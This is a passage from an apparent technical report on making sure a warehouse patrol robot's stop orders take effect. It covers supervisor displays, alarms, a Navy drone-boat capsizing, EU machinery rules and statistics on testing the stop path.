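The Tornado case is relevant because people drew a conclusion from silence, although neither shootdown involved a lost order to hold fire. Patriot's software treated the missing answer as one sign of a hostile missile, when the cause was a broken transponder. A supervisor who assumes robot 4 has stopped because no bad news has arrived makes a similar mistake in the opposite direction. The F/A-18 case is less relevant to lost messages, but it is a reason not to count a second person's agreement as a separate check when both people rely on the same faulty classification.

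### Noticing a robot that keeps moving

FirstEnergy's operators and the Patriot crews worked under pressure with faulty equipment, so it is hard to tell from their cases how well people would notice a misbehaving robot in calmer conditions. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested this by having 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven participants were novices, eleven had intermediate experience and five were experienced.

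The participants watched a map, the robot's camera images and its status, and could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers had recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour. They compared the time of each intervention with a baseline of ten seconds after the robot got stuck at a planned point of failure.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups. They relied on obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. Experienced participants gave the robot more time to solve the problem, and their interventions helped it explore more of the tunnels. After novices intervened, the robot did not cover a significantly larger area than it did when left alone.

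The third tunnel is the most relevant to robot 4. The robot kept driving there instead of getting stuck, but late in the run it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter one it hadn't. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this. Jiang and colleagues do not report the exact number or a detection rate, but the result fits the reasons novices gave for stepping in. A robot that has missed a stop order gives the same kind of clue, since it drives smoothly along a normal route and its only error is that it should have stopped.

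People may also misjudge how well they intervene. On a scale of 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, about the same as experienced participants (6.8), while the intermediate group averaged 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered this question, so each average is based on five to seven people.

Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help instead of relying on them to notice a problem, and novices felt this most strongly. That would work for a robot that detects it is stuck, but robot 4 cannot ask for help with an order it never received.

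The study is small, and its statistics look more certain than they should because the published analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, even though each person contributed four. The conditions were also easier than in the warehouse, because participants had only one robot to watch, a practice session and a display without gaps. The experiment therefore can't show how much longer someone would take with six robots and a screen that sometimes shows old information.

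If the supervisor looks at each of the six robots for five seconds in turn, he leaves robot 4 unwatched for 25 seconds at a time, long enough for it to travel 37.5 metres. If robot 2 then finds a door propped open, he may spend two minutes on that without looking at robot 4. He is most likely to be this busy during an incident, which is also when guards are most likely to enter an aisle.

### When most alarms are false

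An alarm for every loss of contact would probably sound so often, and so rarely indicate a real problem, that the supervisor would learn to ignore it.

Suppose each of the six robots takes the lift rides from the earlier example and loses its signal for 40 seconds in every 2,000. An alarm that sounds after three seconds without a signal would go off about 259 times a day, or once every five and a half minutes, which adds up to almost 95,000 alarms a year. If the supervisor gives 1,000 stop orders a year and sends each one five times, about 18 of them will fail because of a lift ride. Only one alarm in roughly 5,300 would coincide with a lost stop order. A supervisor who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time, but a guard could be injured in one of the remaining cases.

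The 2003 blackout provides some evidence that extra alarms can go unread. While FirstEnergy's own alarms were not working, the regional grid coordinator, MISO, was receiving alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment, but its staff missed them. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, each alarm named a circuit breaker, and an operator had to look up which line it belonged to and sometimes look up separately why that line mattered. Clicking on the alarm did not bring up either answer. Another MISO program, which tests what would happen if further equipment failed, showed several hundred problems at around 15:00. The task force does not say that the number of warnings caused the staff to miss the important ones, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the rate of false alarms.

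False alarms can also do harm when people believe them. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign hit ballistic missiles, and the other two hit friendly aircraft. A crew whose system is usually right has good reason to trust it, and the British inquiry found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had too little training in recognising false alarms. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* notes that interface design can contribute to over-reliance even among highly trained users such as pilots. The supervisor could err by ignoring an alarm that is nearly always false or by acting without thought on one that is nearly always right.

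The objection is strong against an alarm that sounds whenever a robot loses contact, but much weaker against one that sounds only when a robot has not confirmed a stop order. With the same lift rides, lost contact would set off the second alarm about 20 times a year, and nearly every time the supervisor would have a real reason to keep the guard out.

Even a rare and accurate alarm has to reach someone who understands what it means. FirstEnergy's computers correctly paged the IT staff about each server failure, and the staff repaired the server, but the people watching the power lines did not get the pages. In the warehouse, an alert that robot 4 is offline might go to the network technician, who would start checking access points without knowing that a guard was about to walk into the aisle.

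## Making the robot's status visible and testing the stop path

To decide whether the guard may enter the aisle, the supervisor needs to know what he ordered, what robot 4 is doing and how old that information is. If the screen reduces this to one word, such as "idle", he cannot see when the robot's movements conflict with his order.

### Separate fields for the order and the robot

Suppose the supervisor sends order 42, a stop, at 22:14:00. Robot 4 accepts it, but a fault in its drive software keeps it moving. Four seconds later, its panel on the screen could show this:

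| Field | Shown at 22:14:04 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Stop, number 42, sent at 22:14:00 | The control centre's own record |
| Last stage confirmed | Accepted | An acknowledgement with the order's number |
| Observed state | Moving at 1.5 metres per second | The robot's motion sensors |
| Age of observation | At most 1 second | The control centre's clock |
| Aisle camera | Movement | A fixed camera |
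| Entry | Guard must wait | All the fields above |

The supervisor's click changes only the order field. The observed state changes when the robot sends a new report, so he can't mistake his order for its result. Here he can see that robot 4 accepted the stop order but is still driving. Resending the order would probably do little, so he should warn the guard.

The "Entry" status changes to "guard may enter" only when a recent report shows zero speed, the camera shows no movement, and robot 4 has confirmed that it will stay still until someone releases order 42.

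If the robot rejects the order, the panel should show the reason. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, argue that for a person to respond well, a robot has to report the type and severity of an error, not just that something failed. For example, a supervisor who reads "Rejected: the dispatch program is in control" knows he needs to take control himself, which he couldn't tell from "Command error".

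The panel also has to change when reports stop arriving. In the earlier example of stale status, robot 4 sent its last report, "idle", from a junction at 22:13:58. If the company allows three seconds without a report, the panel should change at 22:14:01 from "idle" to "unknown, last seen idle at the junction". The broker's notice of a lost connection could trigger the same change, but it may come more than a minute later, so the panel should not wait for it.

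The "unknown" status should look different from both "moving" and "stopped", and the control centre should treat it as "moving" when deciding whether anyone may enter. The map can keep the robot's last known position and draw a circle around it whose radius grows by 1.5 metres every second. After 20 seconds the radius is 30 metres, and anyone inside the circle could meet the robot.

### Measuring the age of a report

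The age of a report is hard to measure accurately. If the control centre uses the report's timestamp, an error in the robot's clock makes the age wrong. If it counts from the report's arrival, a report that spent ten seconds in a queue looks new.

The control centre can avoid both errors by sending a numbered request every second and having the robot reply with the same number and its current speed. If request 310 goes out at 22:14:05 and the reply arrives at 22:14:07, the speed reading is at most two seconds old, whatever the robot's clock shows. This works only if the robot reads its sensors after it receives the request, because a stored speed sent with the new number would look newer than it is.

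Camera images can also be out of date. *Hector UI* (2025) describes a control screen for rescue and inspection robots. It shows each camera's frame rate and delay in the corner of the image, to reduce errors from outdated information. The emergency stop button is on the same dashboard as the robot's status, so an operator who sees a problem does not have to search for it.

Two people may also see information of different ages. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021) treats the time between two screen updates as a measure of lost information, and studies operators who experience different amounts of this loss. At the warehouse, the supervisor's screen might update every second and the guards' screen every ten seconds. The guards could then see robot 4 standing still while the supervisor sees it moving, although both screens work as designed. Each screen should display the age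 of its information.

None of this works if the screen freezes, because the displayed age freezes too, and the supervisor could see "1 second" for ten minutes. A small separate device could sound a buzzer if it stops receiving a regular signal from the part of the program that draws the panel.

### When no confirmation arrives

The panel should also start a countdown when the supervisor sends a stop order. Based on the earlier results, if robot 4's timer and brakes work, it should be standing still after 6 seconds, or after 21 seconds if it first has to leave a fire exit.

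| Time since the order | What happens if nobody has confirmed the stop |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The control centre repeats the order every second and ends the heartbeats. The guard waits. |
| 6 seconds | An alarm sounds. The supervisor warns everyone near robot 4 by radio that it may be moving. |
| 21 seconds | The control centre locks the aisle's doors against entry. The supervisor sends a guard to look from behind a barrier. |
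| 60 seconds | The supervisor clears the area within 90 metres of the robot's last known position. |

The doors must still open from the inside, since a locked door could trap someone with the robot or block an escape route. If the supervisor doesn't respond to the alarm within ten seconds, perhaps because he is dealing with robot 2, the control centre should call the guards' handsets itself.

If lift rides follow the earlier pattern and there are 1,000 stop orders a year, the alarm would sound about 17 times a year and the doors would lock about 10 times. This would add a modest amount of work, and most alarms would end with a guard finding robot 4 in the lift.

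### A fixed camera as an independent check

The robot's status reports depend on its own sensors, software and radio. A ceiling camera can show whether robot 4 is moving even when the robot's sensors are faulty or its radio has failed.

In the earlier example, the robot obeys 900 of 1,000 stop orders. Suppose the camera shows "standing still" 98% of the time when the robot has stopped and 2% of the time when it hasn't, perhaps because its software confuses robot 4 with robot 5. The supervisor then sees "standing still" 882 times when it is true and twice when it is false. So when the supervisor sees "standing still", the probability that the robot has stopped is 882 / 884, or 99.8%.

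That result depends on the camera failing independently of the robot's link. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 bad cases, the fault that cut off the robot also froze the camera's image while robot 4 was pausing at a junction. The number of false "standing still" pictures then rises from 2 to about 22, and the probability falls to 97.6%. The camera should therefore have its own cable and power supply, and its picture should reach the supervisor without passing through the program that manages the robots. A clock with a second hand in the camera's view would reveal a frozen image.

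A picture of an empty aisle does not prove that the robot has stopped, but it may be enough for the guard to enter if cameras cover every entrance and somebody keeps watching them while she is inside.

### Do better displays help people notice?

Designing a status panel is easier than showing that it helps a supervisor notice a missed stop. In *How are your robot friends doing?*, Seo, Young and Irani (2020) built prototypes to help operators understand the states of several robots quickly and easily, using text, icons, colours, animation and facial expressions. They developed guidelines from a series of pilot studies. However, a display that is easy to understand can still mislead a supervisor if it is out of date, for example if it shows "idle" after the robot has driven off.

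The experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows why a supervisor might need help, but it did not compare one display with another.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an experiment that compares forms of help for people supervising a robot. Participants supervise a Spot robot as it explores an outdoor area in three ten-minute sessions. One session has no alerts, one has alerts when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, and one has alerts from a program that has learned when to give them. Participants also check objects throughout, which keeps them busy, as a real supervisor would be.

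The warehouse company could adapt this design to its own screen. Each supervisor would work two sessions while also handling camera alarms, one with a single status word for each robot and one with separate fields that show how old their data is. The testers would make one robot miss a stop order without warning, then measure how long the supervisor takes to notice and whether he tells the guard to go in. Half the supervisors should start with the new screen, so that practice does not favour either version. At a site with only six supervisors, this test could detect only a large difference.

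### What people beside the robot need

The guard in the aisle can't see the supervisor's panel, and other workers may not know that anyone has ordered a stop, so they need to be able to tell from the robot itself what it is doing. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) describes a meat plant robot that signals its status with lights because workers have their own tasks and can't keep watching it. The lights are green in normal operation, when people are farther away, and red when someone is inside the robot's workspace or a warning zone around it.

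Those colours could mislead a guard at the warehouse, who might take a red light to mean that the robot has stopped. The company has to choose a meaning for each signal, teach it to everyone on the site and use it on all six robots. For example:

| Robot 4's state | Light | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| On patrol | White, flashing slowly | None |
| Stopped until someone releases it | Blue, steady, visible from all sides | One long tone when it stops |
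| No contact with the control centre | Amber, flashing quickly | Repeated beeps |
| Under a technician's control | White and blue, alternating | None |
| Light broken or switched off | None | None |

The blue light should come on only when the motion sensors show zero speed and the robot is refusing new orders to drive. If it came on as soon as the robot accepted a stop, a guard could step in front of a robot that was still rolling. People should treat a robot with no light as moving, so that a broken lamp cannot make it look safe. The lights' different rhythms help people who cannot distinguish the colours, and the sounds alert people who are facing the other way. An American aviation rule that Mavridou and colleagues cite similarly requires warnings to reach at least two senses.

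Robot 4 can switch on the amber light when heartbeats stop arriving, but not when the network delivers the heartbeats and loses only the stop order. In that case the light still shows a normal patrol, which is correct but does not warn the guard. Her handset could warn her by showing that the supervisor has ordered robot 4 to stop and that nobody has confirmed it. If she then sees a flashing white light coming towards her, she knows that the order has failed.

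At night, the amber light shows an intruder that his jammer is working. The company could dim the light when the building is closed and send the same warning to the guards' handsets by short-range radio. The jammer might block that signal too, so this is safe only if the guards assume that any robot that hasn't confirmed a stop is still moving.

Once the guard knows that the order has failed, she needs a way to stop the robot herself. A button on the robot is hard to press while the robot drives past. If she can reach 70 centimetres to either side, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second is within her reach for less than a second. A stop control on her handset works from a distance and gives her more time. The button on the robot is more useful once the robot has halted in front of an obstacle, because pressing it keeps the robot from setting off again when the way is clear.

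### The drone boat that capsized its towboat

An accident in California shows what can happen when the nearest person has no such control. On 23 June 2025, the US Navy was testing small drone boats at Channel Islands Harbor. Support boats were towing the drones out to sea, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. Nobody was supposed to switch it on until the drones were far enough from shore.

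*Project Maven* (Manson, 2026), a book about the American military's use of AI, gives the fullest account, and Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reproduces the passage. One drone's autonomy mode came on while it was still being towed. In that mode, its software required it to keep 80 metres away from every other object. The drone sped away from the towboat with the rope still attached, swerved from side to side in front of the boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water.

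The drone then turned and sped towards the overturned boat, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his own boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third towboat picked him up. He escaped without serious injury. The event lasted three minutes, during which the captain had no way to take control of the drone.

According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent the drone a message that released a safety lock meant to keep it out of autonomy mode. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because releasing the lock is not the same as switching on the mode, and Manson writes only that the mode had "somehow" turned on.

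The Navy's first public statement differed slightly. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a spokesperson cites a preliminary finding that the drone received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China, is reportedly encountering*, which carries a Reuters report, cites an unnamed source who blamed both software failures and human error. A mistaken message that set off a software fault would fit all three accounts, but none confirms it. L3Harris, which supplied the drone's autonomy software, said the operator who sent the message was not its employee.

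In this accident, the drone received a command that nobody meant to send, and the person in danger could neither prevent nor reverse it. No stop order failed. Manson reports that the boats now have a physical button that blocks such accidental commands, and that they prominently display their current mode. A captain who sees that autonomy mode is on can cut the rope or keep his distance. The button, as Manson describes it, would not help a captain on another boat once the drone was moving, so he would need a way to stop the drone from his own boat.

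Something similar could happen if a technician is pulling robot 4 out of a doorway by a strap and the supervisor releases robot 4 instead of robot 5. The robot could drive off with the technician attached. A switch on the robot that blocks every remote order to drive would prevent this, as long as only someone standing beside the robot can switch it back. The company should also test how robot 4's obstacle avoidance responds when somebody is holding the robot, because the drone's rule of keeping 80 metres from other objects was sensible in open water but became dangerous when a rope made that distance impossible.

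Rules for civilian drone boats do not yet close this gap. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) encourages operators to prepare information about their boats' control modes, identifying markings and procedures for intervention and lost communications. This information goes to the Coast Guard officer in charge of the port, who can restrict an operation. The guidance is not binding, does not recommend a way for nearby crews to stop a boat and does not cover government vessels such as the Navy's.

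### European rules from January 2027

European law goes further for machines on land. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) will replace a 2006 directive on machinery from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III sets requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can perform all their essential safety functions in their working area without an operator's constant involvement. This probably includes patrol robots.

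Section 3.2.4 requires such a machine, "where relevant", to have a supervisory function. This is a device through which a supervisor receives information and alerts from a distance and gives a limited set of orders. It has to meet these conditions:

- The supervisor gets a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- The function alerts him to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need his intervention, including ones that are about to occur.
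- He can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- He can do these things only when he can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.
- The machine cannot operate if the supervisory function is not active.

A screen that still shows "idle" after robot 4 has driven away would hardly count as an accurate view. Read literally, the rule about seeing the machine would block a stop order from a supervisor whose camera image has just failed, when he may most need to stop the robot. The rule makes sense for starting and moving a machine, and its drafters may have been thinking mainly of those commands. A manufacturer could reduce this problem by having the robot stop by itself when the supervisor loses his view.

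It is unclear whether a lost radio link makes the supervisory function "inactive". The regulation does not define the word in this context. If it does cover a lost link, robot 4 must stop whenever it loses contact, and the law requires something like a heartbeat timer. The text offers support for both answers:

| The function is inactive without a link | The function can stay active without a link |
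|---|---|
| Its purpose is to let the supervisor receive information remotely, which is impossible without a link. | The regulation defines it as "non permanent" surveillance, so it allows for gaps. |
| Without a link, the supervisor has no complete and accurate view and cannot stop the machine. | The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives orders. |
| A function that nobody can use would offer no protection. | The regulation explicitly requires other machines to stop when a signal is missing, but not these. |

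The stronger reading is probably that "non permanent" describes the supervisor's attention. He need not watch robot 4 all the time, but the function has to be available whenever he looks or an alert arrives. On that reading, a lost link makes the function inactive. However, the regulation sets no time limit, so it is unclear whether the robot must stop after half a second or 30 seconds. Until a court or an official guide answers the question, a company that uses a short timer will be safe on either reading.

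Section 3.3.3 contains the explicit rule about a missing signal, which covers remote-controlled machinery. These machines must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, a safety-related part has a fault, or the machine detects no validation signal within a specified time. For autonomous machines, the same section requires an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge, equipment that detects people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risks. A robot that meets these requirements should halt in front of the guard, but it need not halt when it loses contact.

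Some patrol robots can run autonomously or be driven remotely by staff. While an operator at the control centre is driving robot 4, it would presumably count as remote-controlled and need the validation signal. When the operator hands control back to the robot's software, that explicit requirement no longer applies, although the robot, the radio and the people in the aisle are the same. Keeping the timer running in both modes would be simpler and safer.

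The regulation does not apply to machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The exclusion depends on what the manufacturer designed the machine for, not on who uses it. Robot 4 would be covered, because a private guarding company is not a police force. A standard patrol robot would probably still be covered if a police department bought it, but a model built specially for the police would not. The Navy's drone boats would be exempt even in Europe, because they are both military machines and seagoing vessels.

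### Few written requirements about stopping

Requirements for a new robot come from engineers' specifications as well as from the law. A July 2026 study by Mavridou and colleagues shows what those specifications tend to contain. The researchers gathered 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 standards, reports and papers, and sorted them into 6 categories and 21 subcategories. They then tested the categories on 448 more requirements from 19 other sources, in fields including manufacturing, healthcare, defence and emergency response.

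| Subject of the requirement | First collection (361) | Second collection (448) |
|---|---|---|
| Making the robot's status visible | 35 | 40 |
| Announcing a change of mode | 10 | 6 |
| Overriding the robot or shutting it down | 11 | 4 |
| Recovering from a failure | 11 | 1 |
| Restarting the robot | 4 | 3 |

Only 8 of the 448 requirements in the second collection (1.8%) concern shutdown, recovery or restart. Mavridou and colleagues consider this a real gap in how people specify robots. Only one of the 164 requirements from industrial manufacturing, the field most like the warehouse, is about overriding the robot or shutting it down.

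The figures do not show that robots lack stop functions. The researchers counted only requirements about teamwork, and excluded 375 of the 823 statements they first found because these described a robot acting alone or were unrelated to teamwork. The excluded statements may have included a plain requirement for an emergency stop. Another subcategory, on safe modes, has eight entries in the second collection and includes protective stops for when an operator can no longer command the robot. The sources were also in English, and many came from a single conference.

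Still, a company that copies its specification from such sources could easily write a detailed section on screens and a single line on stopping. It can use the taxonomy as a checklist to avoid this. The first collection includes a useful requirement from an international standard for industrial robots. After a fault stops a robot, it resumes only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. At the warehouse, this would keep the guard from restarting robot 4 while she is standing in its path.

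### A register of running agents

If software agents direct the patrols, the supervisor should see, next to the list of robots, a record of what those agents have started. Each agent's entry should also show which robots it can command and when it last reported. Under the same rule about old information, an agent that has not reported for a set time should appear as "unknown", because the work it started may continue, as with the background commands that keep running after a stop in OpenClaw.

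A register that relies on agents to enter themselves will miss some, so the control centre can check the register against its own log of commands. If a program has sent robot 4 an order in the last hour but is not in the register, the control centre should reject the program's next order to drive and alert the supervisor.

### How often to test the stop path

Robot 4 patrols normally even when its stop function is broken, so a fault can stay hidden until someone tests the function or needs it. A full test starts at the supervisor's usual console, with the robot driving its normal route and the area clear of people. The testers use the fixed camera to measure how long the robot takes to stop and how far it travels in that time. They also check whether the panel and the robot's lights match what they see.

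Suppose a hidden fault breaks the stop path once every 1,000 days on average. A fault is equally likely to occur at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. With weekly tests, that is 3.5 days:

share of time broken = (interval / 2) / average time between faults = 3.5 / 1,000 = 0.35%

| Time between tests | Share of time the stop path is broken |
|---|---|
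| 1 day | 0.05% |
| 7 days | 0.35% |
| 30 days | 1.5% |
| 1 year | About 16% |

The yearly figure is slightly lower than the formula gives because the formula is accurate only when faults are rare within one interval. The calculation assumes that every test finds the fault and that a technician repairs it at once.

Quick tests often miss some faults. The control centre could send a stop order to each robot in its dock every morning. This would check the address, the login and whether the robot accepts the order, but not its brakes or the radio coverage in a back corner. If this daily test can find 80% of faults and only a yearly full test finds the rest, the stop path would be broken more than 3.5% of the time, over 70 times the table's figure for daily tests. Monthly full tests would reduce this to about 0.34%.

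Real stop orders also reveal faults, but only when someone needs the robot to stop. If the supervisor gives 1,000 orders a year, spread evenly over six robots, each robot gets one about every 2.2 days. If the stop path breaks, there is then about a 70% chance that a real order will fail before the next weekly test finds the fault. Daily tests reduce that chance to about 20%. A robot that people often need to stop therefore needs more frequent tests, ideally at the start of every shift.

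The company should also test what happens when a stop fails. The testers could block robot 4's reports to see whether the panel changes to "unknown", freeze the panel to see whether the buzzer sounds, or disconnect the fixed camera. They could leave an order unconfirmed without warning the supervisor, and measure how long it takes a guard to hear about it. The robot's lights need tests as well. The European regulation requires a way to check warning devices that are essential for safety, and the operator must be able to tell when one has failed.

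Every test carries a small risk that the tester will forget to restore a setting and so create a hidden fault. The last step of the test should therefore be an ordinary stop order, with every setting back to normal.

### What 300 successful stops prove

Testing also has to show how often a working stop path fails by chance, for instance because a message gets lost. Suppose the company gives robot 4 a stop order 300 times and it stops every time. The failure rate could still be well above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be:

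0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

If the robot stops in all 300 trials, the company can conclude with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a robot with a rate of 1% or higher would pass every trial at most about 5% of the time. Three hundred trials are too few to show that the rate is below 0.1%, since a robot that failed on average once in 1,000 orders would pass them all about 74% of the time.

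Dividing 3 by the number of faultless trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. To support a limit of 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for 0.01% it needs about 30,000. One failure among 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Excluding that failure because someone later explained it would make the result look better than it is.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred stops beside an access point don't show whether a stop would work in the lift, and 300 stops within ten minutes are little more than one test of the network that evening. The trials should cover different places, hours and loads, with extra trials where robot 4 loses contact most often.

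Software updates reduce the evidence further. If all six robots are identical and each gets one test a day, the company collects 300 trials in 50 days. But if the supplier changes the software every 30 days, each version gets at most 180 trials. Even if every test succeeds, the company can then only put an upper limit of about 1.7% on the failure rate.
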